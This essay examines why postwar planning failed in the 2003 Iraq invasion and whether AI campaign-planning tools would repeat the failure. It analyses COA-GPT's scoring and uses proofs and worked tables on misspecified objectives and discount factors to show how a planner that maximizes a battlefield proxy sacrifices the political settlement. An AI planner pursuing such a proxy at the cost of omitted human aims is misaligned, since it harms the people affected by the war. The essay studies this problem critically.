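The land command's own planners saw that the invasion might undermine its purpose. They wargamed their plan in January and February 2003, and a team under Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson, the chief of intelligence planning, looked for its weaknesses. By mid-February some of the planners had concluded that the campaign "would produce conditions at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". The campaign aimed to break every means by which the regime controlled Iraq. If it succeeded, nobody would control the country for a time, and there would be a risk of crime, terrorists entering Iraq, attacks by former members of the regime and the loss of any weapons of mass destruction. These planners wanted the plan to cover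 the borders, identify the sites that troops should protect at once and set aside enough forces to restore control.

They put this to the land commander, Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who kept the combat plan as it was. The Iraqi army was the most immediate threat to his soldiers, and he did not have enough troops to both fight it and secure the country. He accepted more risk in early Phase IV to reduce the risk in Phase III. Nobody on the staff was willing to raise the matter again. McKiernan did approve a follow-on plan for Phase IV, ECLIPSE II, but its final draft came out on 12 April, three days after Baghdad fell. The planners still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep running local services.

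McKiernan's decision was defensible given what he knew, but it had serious consequences. The plan sent most forces straight to Baghdad instead of leaving them in rear areas to provide security. Garner had intended to start reconstruction in the southern city of Basra as soon as troops secured it, but learned only in the second week of March that the invasion route made this impossible. ORHA would have to wait in Kuwait, and under the Phase IV plan it would enter Baghdad after 120 days.

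The speed of the invasion also caused trouble, because Phase III ended so early that the occupation began with two fewer Army divisions than planners had expected. The troops in Baghdad were mostly armoured and mechanized units, trained to fight the Republican Guard, not to police a city. Marines due to occupy the south had gone as far north as Tikrit, and a division in Kuwait had to drive north to replace them. Most units did not reach their occupation zones until early May. In Mosul, where Iraqi troops and police fled on 11 April, 31 people died on the first day of unrest, and American forces first responded with 200 special operations soldiers.

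One of the two missing divisions was still unloading in Kuwait when major combat ended. The other, the 1st Cavalry, never came because Rumsfeld and Franks halted its deployment when US forces entered Baghdad. OPLAN 1003V had called for reinforcements to keep arriving until the Phase IV objectives were met, and nobody consulted the planning staffs about the change.

The same campaign protected parts of postwar Iraq very well. Planners feared that Saddam would set fire to the oil fields, as his forces had done in Kuwait in 1991, so they assigned particular units to secure them, including some 2,300 paratroopers at Kirkuk. Army Rangers seized the Hadithah Dam on the Euphrates in a night raid on 1 April and held it for more than two weeks. Aid organizations helped identify hospitals, relief facilities and historical sites that aircraft should avoid. These successes suggest that an invading army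 can attend to the aftermath while it fights. This one did so where someone had identified a postwar danger in advance and assigned troops to it. Target planners had listed the ministries as sites to spare, but no unit was assigned to stop others from destroying them.

### The list in the Army's own library

In February 2003 Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the US Army War College published *Reconstructing Iraq*. The paper compared earlier American occupations and set out what an occupation of Iraq would require. It called the possibility of winning the war and losing the peace "real and serious". Crane and Terrill argued that an occupation would have to last a long time, and that Iraqis would grow more suspicious of American motives the longer it went on. They doubted that Iraqis would accept exiles as leaders, and wrote that planning to rebuild Iraqi politics would probably be harder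 than planning for combat.

They also drew up a table of 135 tasks, from providing security to handing over power, and showed who would have to do each at every stage. RAND calls it the most comprehensive list of postwar tasks that anyone produced inside or outside the government. In the first six months the military would handle 70 of the tasks alone and share another 28 with civilians, almost three-quarters of the total. Crane and Terrill marked 35 as critical because the mission could well fail if the army did not start on them immediately.

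The table conflicted with the division of labour at CENTCOM, where commanders expected civilians to take over once the fighting ended. Crane and Terrill reasoned that civilian agencies would not yet be able to do the work, whoever was formally responsible for it. Their study came out about a month before the invasion, which was late to change the size or route of the force but left enough time to arrange guards for ministries.

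Not all of these warnings were correct. Many officials also prepared for large numbers of refugees and widespread hunger, neither of which came. Someone reading all the forecasts in February 2003 would have had some trouble telling which to believe. Even so, public order came up repeatedly, and a plan that covered several possibilities would not have depended on picking the right forecast.

### Why the warnings changed so little

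RAND puts much of the blame on the optimism of senior officials. In its view, the failure was that nobody seriously challenged their assumptions or prepared for the possibility that they were wrong, not that the assumptions were unreasonable in themselves. Officials also had reason not to challenge them, because once Bush had decided to invade, a warning about the occupation could look like an attempt to obstruct the decision. Supporters of the war had argued that stabilizing Iraq would be manageable, and opponents had argued the opposite.

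Diplomacy also discouraged open preparation. Bush was seeking support at the United Nations, and a visible plan to occupy Iraq would have suggested that war was certain. The Pentagon gave its enlarged Iraq office the vague name Office of Special Plans for this reason, and the British government also worried about planning openly. Bush apparently decided in October 2002 that the Defense Department would lead the postwar effort, but the directive came only in January. None of the officials RAND interviewed could explain the delay, though some suspected diplomacy was the reason.

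Optimism explains less of the generals' neglect. By his own account, Franks expected Phase IV to last for years and feared disorder, and McKiernan had heard directly from his staff what might go wrong. Both still gave priority to combat. Franks wanted to handle "the day of" and leave "the day after" to Washington, and his memoirs never identify what specific mission US troops should have had in Phase IV. The officials who were supposed to handle "the day after" also lacked an organization that could do the work. The National Security Council could have settled who was responsible, but it did not answer repeated requests for guidance or resolve the long dispute between the State and Defense Departments. It did not issue its strategic guidance until late March, after the war had begun.

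From January 2003 the war and the aftermath both came under Rumsfeld, but this single chain of command made little difference. Garner reported to him directly and still did not learn the main direction of the attack until days before it began. Rumsfeld also had Garner drop Tom Warrick, the leader of the Future of Iraq project, three days after Warrick had agreed to join ORHA. Soldiers, diplomats and aid officials from separate agencies did work together fairly well on humanitarian relief. They all expected a refugee crisis, so they had a reason to cooperate. Separation seems to have done the most harm where senior officials did not believe there was a problem to work on.

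The Australian writers Justin Kelly and Mike Brennan trace the problem to military doctrine. In *Alien* (2009) they argue that the operational level of war, which was meant to connect battles to policy, became a separate domain in which generals design campaigns and political leaders do little more than sponsor them. Franks's split between the two days fits this description closely, as does Iklé's older complaint that officers plan operations skillfully but lose sight of the outcome. But civilians such as Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz were deeply involved in the war plans from the beginning. Hendrickson and Tucker describe the invasion as a test of the theory that civilians should intervene in military planning and force their views down the chain of command, though they also say that the armed forces treated public order as "somebody else's business". Iraq therefore supports Kelly and Brennan's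 account of military habits, but it also shows that closer civilian control does not help much if civilians use it to make the force smaller and faster.

The political scientist Aaron Rapport offers a psychological explanation in *Waging War, Planning Peace* (2015). He draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant tasks abstractly, focusing on why they are worth doing, and think more concretely as the tasks get closer, about how to do them and what could go wrong. For leaders in 2002, the invasion was near and the occupation distant, so they could examine the invasion's practical difficulties closely while judging the occupation by how attractive its goals were. The December 2001 briefing is consistent with this explanation, since it listed appealing results for Phase IV but no known duration.

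Rapport's theory also helps explain why intelligent people could be careful about one part of a war and careless about the next, but it is harder to separate from other explanations in this case. Planners did think concretely about oil fires and refugees, perhaps because these would come during the fighting, but also because both had happened in 1991. The officers in Peterson's team thought concretely about the collapse of the regime because it was their job to look for weaknesses. If an assignment can overcome the effect of distance, organizations have some control over that effect.

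The best-supported explanation combines optimism with divided responsibility. Senior officials assumed that Iraqis would keep order, so they did not expect the United States to have to provide security. Because responsibility was divided, nobody had both the duty and the authority to add security back to the plans. The officers who noticed the gap could only ask a commander to take more risk in battle for the sake of a task that officially belonged to someone else.

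### Would a better plan have worked?

Hendrickson and Tucker think that crime, insurgency and conflict between Iraq's communities followed almost inevitably from breaking the Iraqi state. They accept that planners neglected Phase IV and that a different plan could probably have prevented the worst of the looting, including the destruction of the ministries. But they argue that any invasion would have left a gap between the fall of the regime and the arrival of enough troops to replace it. The United States also lacked those troops. Keeping 108,000 to 150,000 soldiers in Iraq already strained its forces, and allies were unlikely to supply the rest of the 300,000 to 400,000 that critics wanted, because public opinion in most allied countries was against the war. The lesson they draw is "don't do it at all", rather than to do it better next time.

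Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, gives more weight to American choices. He imagines an ideal invasion, with 400,000 NATO troops trained in counterinsurgency, a provisional Iraqi government ready to take office, Iraqi soldiers recalled to help secure the cities, and Iran and Syria helping to seal the borders. Because so much would have had to be different, he considers some strife practically unavoidable, but he argues that better decisions would have made a full-blown insurgency less likely and reduced its scale. In his view, the United States made a hard task harder by sending too few troops, planning poorly for the occupation, disbanding the Iraqi army, having no government in waiting, and removing too many members of Saddam's Ba'ath party from public posts.

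Byman also shows why correcting these mistakes one at a time might have helped less than expected. Some alternatives would have angered different Iraqis, who would have lost out under the new policy. Some choices also dated from long before the war. For example, the US armed forces had turned away from counterinsurgency, and by 2003 no planner could reverse that in a few months.

The insurgency's rapid growth gives some support to both sides. According to Byman, coalition forces suffered several hundred attacks in June 2003 and about a thousand in November, while American deaths in hostile incidents rose from 15 to 58 a month. A movement that grows this quickly probably has deep causes, but this one also grew in months when, as RAND puts it, insurgents and criminal gangs could assemble with impunity. RAND grants that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, but draws a "strong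 inference" that imposing order from the first day would have denied the insurgency the political space to take root. Hendrickson and Tucker would answer that there were no troops to impose it with. The coalition could have protected the ministries in April 2003, but it probably could not have prevented the insurgency altogether.

The neglect mattered even if no plan could have made the occupation succeed with the troops available. If public order in Iraq needed 400,000 soldiers and the United States could sustain 150,000, a serious plan for Phase IV would have shown the shortfall before the invasion, when Bush could still have changed the aim, waited or decided against war. RAND recommends that planners begin with the political circumstances they want at the end and work backward to the fighting. Planning in that order might produce a better occupation, and it might also show that no available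 option would achieve the desired end.

### Which of these causes could an AI planner share?

If CENTCOM had used an AI planner in 2002, it would have repeated the mistakes that came from the human planners' instructions and data. The land command calculated how many brigades it needed for security, but its staff assumed the Iraqi police would be effective and counted only the units already available. An AI planner given the same assumption and the same units could have compared thousands of ways to spread those brigades across Iraq, but the comparison would not have shown that the police would go home.

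An AI planner could also have repeated McKiernan's choice. If its objective was to defeat the Iraqi army quickly and with few losses, or if its planning horizon ended with Phase III, holding troops back to guard Basra or the ministries would only have lowered its score. A planner that learned mainly from the 1991 war might well have prepared for burning oil wells and refugees, as the human planners did.

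Other causes were more human. Peterson's colleagues stopped raising their concern after a senior officer rejected it, whereas software has no career to protect and can attach the same warning to every version of a plan. It also has no rivalry with other departments and needs no office space in Kuwait. CENTCOM's staff spent most of their limited time on combat, but a computer could estimate the aftermath of each route to Baghdad without taking time away from combat planning, if someone had built a usable model of the aftermath. It is less certain that software would avoid Rapport's effect. A planning program that uses a formula weighs later events according to its discount factor and does not become vaguer about them. But a language model learns from human writing and may have picked up the habit of describing battles in detail and peace in generalities.

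The political causes would have remained even if planners had used AI. Leaders who want to avoid discussing occupation can keep it out of a computer's instructions as easily as out of a meeting. An AI system could have read the Future of Iraq papers in minutes, but someone would have had to supply them, and Garner first heard of the project at his February conference, less than four weeks before the war.

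## What do today's AI planning tools aim at?

An AI planner can take the political settlement into account only if people build it into the system. They can do this through the mission instructions, the list of actions the planner builds plans from, or the score they use to compare those plans. Armed forces keep most of their planning software secret, but two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published an experimental planner in enough detail for outsiders to check all three.

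### Inside COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a system for drafting courses of action faster. The system is now outdated because it ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from late 2023, but the paper includes its prompt. A user supplies the mission, a terrain description and a list of both sides' units. Within seconds, the model returns one or more courses of action, each with a name, a short strategy summary and one command for every friendly unit. The user picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language. Once the user approves it, a simulator runs it several times and outputs the results.

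The simulator was StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with a custom map and military units in place of the game's own. In the scenario, called Operation TigerClaw, an American task force attacks across a river valley. It has 16 units, mostly armour, against 17 enemy units, mostly mechanized infantry. The enemy waits in fixed positions at the crossings and opens fire when the attackers come into range.

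The mission statement tells the attackers to cross from the west bank to the east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the top right corner of the map. It gives no reason for seizing it. Goecks and Waytowich also gave the model a few lines of doctrine, which list six forms of maneuver, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks. The extract omits the stability tasks in US Army doctrine, such as restoring public order and essential services.

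The model could choose between two commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy it meets on the way, and the other sends a unit after a particular enemy unit. (The sample plan in the prompt also contains a plain move order, which is not on the list of permitted commands.) There is no command for holding fire, guarding a building or letting a surrounded enemy leave. Each unit follows its command until the battle ends or the user issues a new plan.

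The score adds 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and each enemy unit neutralized, and subtracts 10 for each retreat over a bridge already crossed and each friendly unit lost. As Goecks and Waytowich describe it, the score has no points for taking the objective in the corner of the map, so it is a proxy even for the tactical mission.

The language model planned from the words of the mission, and the researchers used these points only afterwards, to judge its plans. Older planners for the same scenario learned by trial and error from rewards in the game, and the best of them needed 112,000 simulated battles. Adding a political aim to a trained agent means changing its reward, whereas a language model might respond to a sentence in its instructions. In COA-GPT's case, the instructions and the score had the same goal.

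Goecks and Waytowich had each version of the system write five plans and simulated each plan ten times. COA-GPT, working from text alone and without human help, scored higher on average than the trained agents. After two rounds of human comments, the best version came within 3.4 percent of the score of a human expert who steered the units throughout the battle. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because it gave each unit a single order at the start.

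The paper presents the results as evidence that the plans matched the commander's intent. In the experiment, that intent consisted of two scripted comments, one for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, and one for the scout to go to one bridge and the remaining ground units to move towards the enemy's artillery. The plans changed accordingly, which shows that the system could follow tactical corrections, but nobody tested whether it could follow political ones.

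### One battle, two aftermaths

An invented battle in this scenario shows what the score can measure. The attackers get 14 of their units across, one of which later retreats across its bridge. They lose five units and destroy all 17 enemy units.

| Event | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly units advancing over a bridge | 14 | +140 |
| Enemy units neutralized | 17 | +170 |
| Retreats over a bridge | 1 | −10 |
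| Friendly units lost | 5 | −50 |
| Total | | 250 |

The score is 250 whatever happens after the last shot, as in the river port example. In one version, the villagers on the east bank return within a week, their council meets again, and the enemy government, having lost the valley, asks for terms. In another, the shelling has cut off the water supply, the villagers' sons start shooting at patrols, and the war goes on for two years.

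The score also ranks ways of ending the battle. If the two commanders agreed on a local ceasefire, the enemy marched away, and all 16 attacking units crossed unharmed, the outcome would earn 160 points. That is 90 fewer than the battle in which the attacker lost five units, because the score awards 10 points for each enemy killed and none for an enemy who leaves. The planner could not have proposed the ceasefire anyway, since neither of its commands allows for one.

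### Larger designs since 2024

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes software for the whole planning process but reports no experiment. Park is an officer at South Korea's defence ministry, and Kim works for the state's defence research agency. In their design, AI models process the order from higher headquarters, map the terrain and the probable enemy positions, and generate courses of action. The software then wargames each course of action against the enemy's most likely plan and recommends one to the commander, who makes the final decision.

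Park and colleagues restrict their design to tactics and the operational level because, they write, strategy involves diplomacy and politics as well as military matters. At the operational level, the simulation reduces each unit to an index of its combat power, and the typical goal is the core of the enemy's forces, such as an army group's command post. The software compares courses of action by their probability of success, the damage each side can expect and the reliability of the estimates. In the worked example, the end state is an enemy neutralized within the area of operations. The design includes hospitals and cultural sites as civil considerations that may influence the operation.

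The restriction is understandable for a first design, but the operational level is supposed to connect battles to the purpose of the war, and this design defines it in a way that excludes that purpose. Political aims could still enter through the higher headquarters' order, from which the software extracts the end state. If the order required that a province's elected council still be governing in six months, a language model could copy that into its analysis of the mission. But the next step is a wargame made of combat power indices, which cannot estimate whether a council will survive, so the requirement would be lost unless someone modeled the council as well.

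A planning model can be designed to look past the end of combat, at least on paper. In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) describe a model for national strategy that considers alliances, economics and diplomacy over 5 to 20 years. Their reported results are hard to credit, because their training text comes to 2 billion tokens (word fragments), yet they say the model processed 2 trillion, which would mean going through the whole text a thousand times. The training method has another problem, which is that part of it consists of officers choosing the better of two plans. This trains the model to produce plans that officers like when they read them, and officers may like a plan for a peace that would fail.

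### Thunderforge and Agent Network

The American programs are meant for larger operations than a river crossing. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, announced a project called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that Scale AI would lead the work with the arms maker Anduril and Microsoft, starting at the headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) listed campaign development, resource allocation and strategic assessment among Thunderforge's uses.

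Thunderforge is also meant to criticize plans. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, several AI agents examine a war plan in parallel, each covering a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. The Indo-Pacific headquarters tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Such an agent could have helped the planners of Phase IV in 2002. Developers could easily add one that only checks whether a plan specifies who will govern, with what police and on whose money, but they may not think of it if they divide the agents' work by military domain.

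By the autumn of 2026, publicity for Thunderforge was mostly about speed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, describes a test by an unnamed defence research organization in which planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with work of equal or better quality. Mission analysis is only the opening step of planning, but Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page, applies the same figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole. The claim about quality also depends on the testers' criteria, because a mission analysis can meet every staff college standard without addressing what the enemy's successor government would accept.

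The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), made Agent Network one of seven priority projects in the AI strategy it issued on 9 January. The project covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The strategy requires monthly reports on how fast each project deploys its software and how much time it saves in operations. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

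These measures apply to the programs, not the plans they produce, so they do not show that an agent scores a campaign by its speed. They do affect what developers will work on. Cutting planning time from a week to a day gives a team a number to report every month, while spending half a year learning to represent a political settlement does not, unless the definition of mission impact includes that work. The strategy leaves that definition to the Pentagon's AI office.

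When the program started in June 2026, its description no longer mentioned campaign planning. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* explains that agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not choose or strike targets on their own. The program continued after the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported.

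### Where the simulations stop the clock

When a planner learns from simulations, or its users test its plans in them, the training or testing covers only the period simulated. TigerClaw ends when the battle does. One reason is the computation a longer run would take. The best trained agent went through 70 million time steps in its 112,000 battles, or about 625 steps per battle. If each run had continued into an aftermath nine times as long as the fighting, the same number of runs would have needed 700 million steps, and the agent would have learned nothing from the extra 630 million under that score.

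Running the simulation longer would not have been enough to show the aftermath, because the scenario contains only friendly units, hostile units, a river and bridges. Once the last hostile unit was gone, the surviving units would stay on the east bank indefinitely, with no inhabitants who might flee, vote or take up arms. To simulate the aftermath usefully, the model would need people and institutions, and rules for how they react to what the army did, which would be much harder to build than a longer run.

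Human wargames have often stopped at the same point, as the American games of 2002 did. Developers now use AI to make such games quicker to prepare and play. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is working on this because traditional wargames take so much labour that staffs can play only a few. High-end computer simulations such as AFSIM, a widely used military simulator, are also labour-intensive. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an AI-supported wargame at the Army's staff college in November 2025 and praises it for getting more done and for helping novice planners apply doctrine. In one 2025 experiment, the U.S. Air Force measured operators' performance, their workload and how well they worked with the software. A later experiment in the series aimed to speed up decisions and produce more options.

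None of these measures covers how far into a war a game continues. That is reasonable for the Air Force experiments, which dealt with battle management, where decisions take minutes. The omission matters more at a theater headquarters. A staff that can play a campaign in one day instead of five could use the other four days to play out the months after the ceasefire or to play four more invasions. A program that promises to test more courses of action encourages staffs to play more invasions.

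### Plans written in words

Another kind of planning tool uses a language model to draft a campaign plan as text, and has no numerical score. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) is a first-hand account by a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan. He and his colleagues used language models to summarize, reorganize and draft material for a campaign plan, working mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, through the Maven Smart System. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through the same platform in the 2026 war with Iran.

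These plans did include politics. US Forces Japan has to keep troops ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, often all at once, and the models' answers covered all of these duties. Denzel and his colleagues asked the models for a single framework that would define the command's purpose. Each answer was orderly and easy to defend but flawed, usually because it made one role serve another. After comparing the flaws, the planners concluded that no single framework would work and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and priorities.

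Denzel therefore warns that language models readily produce plans with evenly weighted objectives and a task for every problem. Such plans look finished, but they can hide that nobody has decided which objective takes priority when two compete. In his view, data cannot reveal the right priority, because a commander has to choose it and answer for it.

Suppose a draft plan gives equal priority to destroying an enemy corps and to keeping a province's administration running, and the commander has one brigade to spare. The brigade can pursue the corps or guard the province's offices. The draft has a good paragraph on each aim, so a reader checking that it covers the postwar settlement will be satisfied. But it leaves the choice to whoever has to give the brigade its order, probably in a hurry, while the corps is still within reach. Much the same happened with Baghdad's ministries, which the plans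 mentioned but no unit guarded.

A plan written in prose can mention the settlement on every page and still neglect it, because the staff don't have to put a number on how much it matters. Designers who use a formula must at least write down how many points a functioning council is worth compared with a destroyed tank, and anyone who reads the formula can object to the number.

Denzel goes further and argues that the fault is structural, so better prompts cannot fix it. He seems right about authority, since a model's ranking of the objectives is only a proposal until the commander adopts it, but his claim seems doubtful as a description of what the models can do. A planner can instruct a language model to rank the objectives, or to write a version in which the province always comes before the pursuit, and then show the commander the trade-offs of each ranking. Denzel himself recommends something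 similar, which is to compare several framings and analyze where each one fails. His evidence comes from one peacetime headquarters, with no comparison group of planners who worked without AI, and he acknowledges that staffs wrote evenly balanced plans long before AI.

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that add some evidence on how people use such tools. On 18 July, officers in a game about the Pacific used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Its first recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour later, one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

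In the exercise on 1 July, Army strategists drafted an American policy response to a simulated Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first suggestion. Taiwan bears on almost any crisis between the two countries, but the strategists never raised it, and it appeared in neither the software's output nor the scenario papers.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by its design, raise a consideration for which it has no precedent. They call their evidence anecdotal, and one omission by a 2024 model is weak support for such a general claim. Taiwan certainly appeared in GPT-4o's training data, so the model seems to have left out something familiar that nobody had asked about, rather than failed to imagine something new. That may be more worrying for war termination. Planners usually forget the settlement because the order in front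 of them is about something else, seldom because they cannot imagine it, and an assistant that stays within the order will omit it too. If the team then fixes its attention on the assistant's first draft, as happened on 18 July, the omission becomes harder to correct. The remedy is simple, though, since a single question about regional consequences might well have brought Taiwan into both the human and the machine answers.

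### How much can outsiders know?

Of these tools, only COA-GPT has a public prompt, score and list of commands. Park and colleagues write that several countries are developing such systems and that secrecy makes their progress hard to judge. For Thunderforge and Agent Network, the public record covers who builds and receives them, what officials and contractors say they are for, and some claims about speed. It doesn't show what instructions the agents work from, what counts as success in the simulations, or whether anyone enters the president's termination criteria.

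It is therefore an inference that these tools neglect the settlement. The published designs support it because they compare plans by combat results, as do the programs' advertisements and reports, which focus on speed. But contractors advertise what they can measure, and a press release about targeting reveals little about what a planning staff types into a classified system. Under American doctrine, planners are still supposed to start from the national end state, and a language model given the full guidance will have that text in its input. Scale AI itself leaves it to the commander to set strategic intent. Denzel's account also counts against the simplest version of the inference, because the models he used on classified networks dealt with diplomacy and alliances at length, and he complained instead that nobody had set the priorities.

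### Tools that were only meant for tactics

A defender of COA-GPT could fairly answer that it plans a river crossing, and that neither a task force commander nor a tool that helps with the crossing should be expected to design a constitution. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, treat mission planning narrowly, as assigning aircraft and other assets to targets and choosing routes. They found that AI usually did this worse than conventional optimization methods, though it could react faster when a new threat appeared. Even for this narrow task, they warn that developers without military knowledge may fail to recognize bad behaviour and so write an unsuitable reward. A route planner that keeps a crew away from air defences does not need postwar aims, and adding them would only make it harder to test.

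The defence works as long as people at a higher level keep the political aim in mind and turn it into limits on the tool's plans. A tactical planner can treat these limits as fixed rules, for instance that a certain bridge must remain standing or that no shell may land near the waterworks. In Iraq, units ordered to secure the oil fields could do so without any platoon leader having to think about the country's budget.

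Leaving the aim to a higher headquarters works less well for the programs that followed. Thunderforge serves headquarters that plan whole campaigns, the January strategy put campaign planning and the kill chain into one project, and Park and colleagues apply the same three criteria to a battalion's attack on a hill and to operations against an army group. At the higher levels, there may be no one further up to add the missing aim, because the staff using the tool was supposed to supply it.

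Even at the river, limits set by higher authorities help only if the tool can represent them. A user of COA-GPT could add an instruction to the mission to spare the villages on the east bank, and the model might well send its units around them. The longer route could lead to the loss of a unit or two and let some of the enemy escape. The simulator would then give the plan a lower score, and the results would not show the benefit to the villages.

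## Would a planner that maximizes battlefield success leave out the settlement?

A planner that ignores the settlement may damage it systematically, rather than at random from war to war. A mathematical argument from AI safety research suggests that if the battle and the settlement draw on the same resources, a planner that searches hard enough for battlefield success will tend to take troops, time and money away from the settlement.

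### How an omitted aim loses its resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model. A person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine receives an objective that counts only J of them, where J < L. The features compete for limited resources, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises whenever any feature rises. The machine then changes the world step by step towards the highest score it can reach.

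According to the first theorem, if the machine settles anywhere, every uncounted feature must be at its minimum. To see why, suppose it settled in a state where some uncounted feature was still above its minimum. It could lower that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature, which would raise its score. That state was therefore not the best it could reach, so it would not have settled there.

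Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score only the first two. The site's total value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

A war can follow the same pattern. Let v stand for battlefield success and s for the quality of the settlement. Suppose that v² + s² cannot exceed 100, because both need the same troops and time, and that the war's full value is v + s. The army starts at the top of this table:

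| Battlefield success (v) | Settlement (s) | Full value (v + s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

A planner that scores only v moves down the table to the bottom row. The first step is a real improvement, because an army that can barely fight gains a lot from a few more troops. The last step gains 0.4 points of battlefield success and loses 2.8 points of settlement. Anyone who tested the planner only on the first two rows would conclude that its objective worked well.

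### What the theorem requires

An omitted feature can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the person is certain to end up as badly off as one cares to specify. First, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or bad. This happens, for example, when each extra unit of a feature brings less benefit or uses more resources than the last. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to cause that much harm.

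Either condition can fail. If the army could always trade one point of settlement for one point of battlefield success, every division of its resources would have the same full value, so leaving out the settlement would not lower it. Or suppose a neighbouring power would keep s from falling below 5 whatever the army did. The planner would then stop at a v of about 8.7, and the full value would be 13.7, up from 12.4 at the start.

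The invasion of Iraq fits the first part of the model well, because combat and security competed for the same scarce troops and the settlement could get much worse. But the model also assumes that any settlement remains possible with less battlefield success, which is often false in war. An army that loses a province usually has little say in who governs it. A planner that pursues victory therefore also helps the settlement until the army has won enough to obtain terms, and the two goals begin to compete only after that.

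The theorem also describes the long run, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. A real planner chooses from a finite list of plans, and its users can change the objective between runs. We can therefore infer the direction of the effect from the theorem, but not how much damage a particular planner would do.

Adding the settlement to the objective may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that count every feature people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one of its examples, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the war example, a planner that maximizes 100v + s counts the settlement but ends up with an s of only 0.1.

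Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but acknowledge that the proof doesn't show these proxies are likely. Small errors in the weights may also do little harm. For example, a planner that maximizes 4v + 3s would choose v = 8 and s = 6, for a full value of 14, compared with a best possible value of 14.1.

### A fast plan and a slow plan

Most military planners choose between a few distinct plans, so a second example may be closer to their work. Under the Fast plan, forces drive straight for the enemy capital. Under the Slow plan, they secure towns on the way and keep local officials in their posts.

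| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Cost | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of a stable country after a win | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of both winning and a stable country | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Score if only victory counts, at 100 points | 90 | 80 |
| Score with 300 more points for a stable settlement | 147 | 215 |

Fast leads by 10 points if only victory counts, but Slow leads by 68 when a settlement is included at 300 points. The staff don't need to agree on exactly 300. Slow's probability of producing a stable country is 0.26 higher, so it scores higher overall whenever a settlement is worth more than 10 ÷ 0.26, or about 38 points. Slow is therefore the better choice even for someone who values the settlement half as much as the victory.

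The choice is more sensitive to the forecast of what follows a win. If Slow's chance of leaving a stable country were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the two plans would be almost tied, at 147 for Fast and 147.5 for Slow. The example also gives defeat a value of zero. Slow loses the war twice as often, so if defeat were valued below −1,360 points, Fast would be the better plan even with the settlement included. Such a low value might be reasonable for a country fighting for its survival, but not for the United States in 2003.

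### How a discount factor removes the peace

A planner can count the settlement at its full 300 points and still choose Fast if the settlement comes late and the planner discounts the future. The next table shows what happens if victory counts immediately and the 300 points arrive after 60 months:

| Discount factor | Present value of the settlement | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 147 | 215 |
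| 0.99 per month | 164 | 121 | 154 |
| 0.95 per month | 14 | 93 | 86 |
| 0.99 per day | 0.000003 | 90 | 80 |

The planner switches back to Fast when the monthly discount factor falls below about 0.966. At that factor, a result loses a third of its value for each year of delay. Few governments would openly adopt such a rule, but a programmer can do so by accident, because the effect of a discount factor depends on the length of each step. A factor of 0.99, a common choice for agents trained by trial and error, leaves the settlement with over half its value after five years if each step is a month, but only about a hundred-millionth if each step is a day. A planner that works in days needs a factor of at least about 0.9989 to choose Slow. Steps in a combat simulation may last only a few seconds, which would require a factor even closer to 1.

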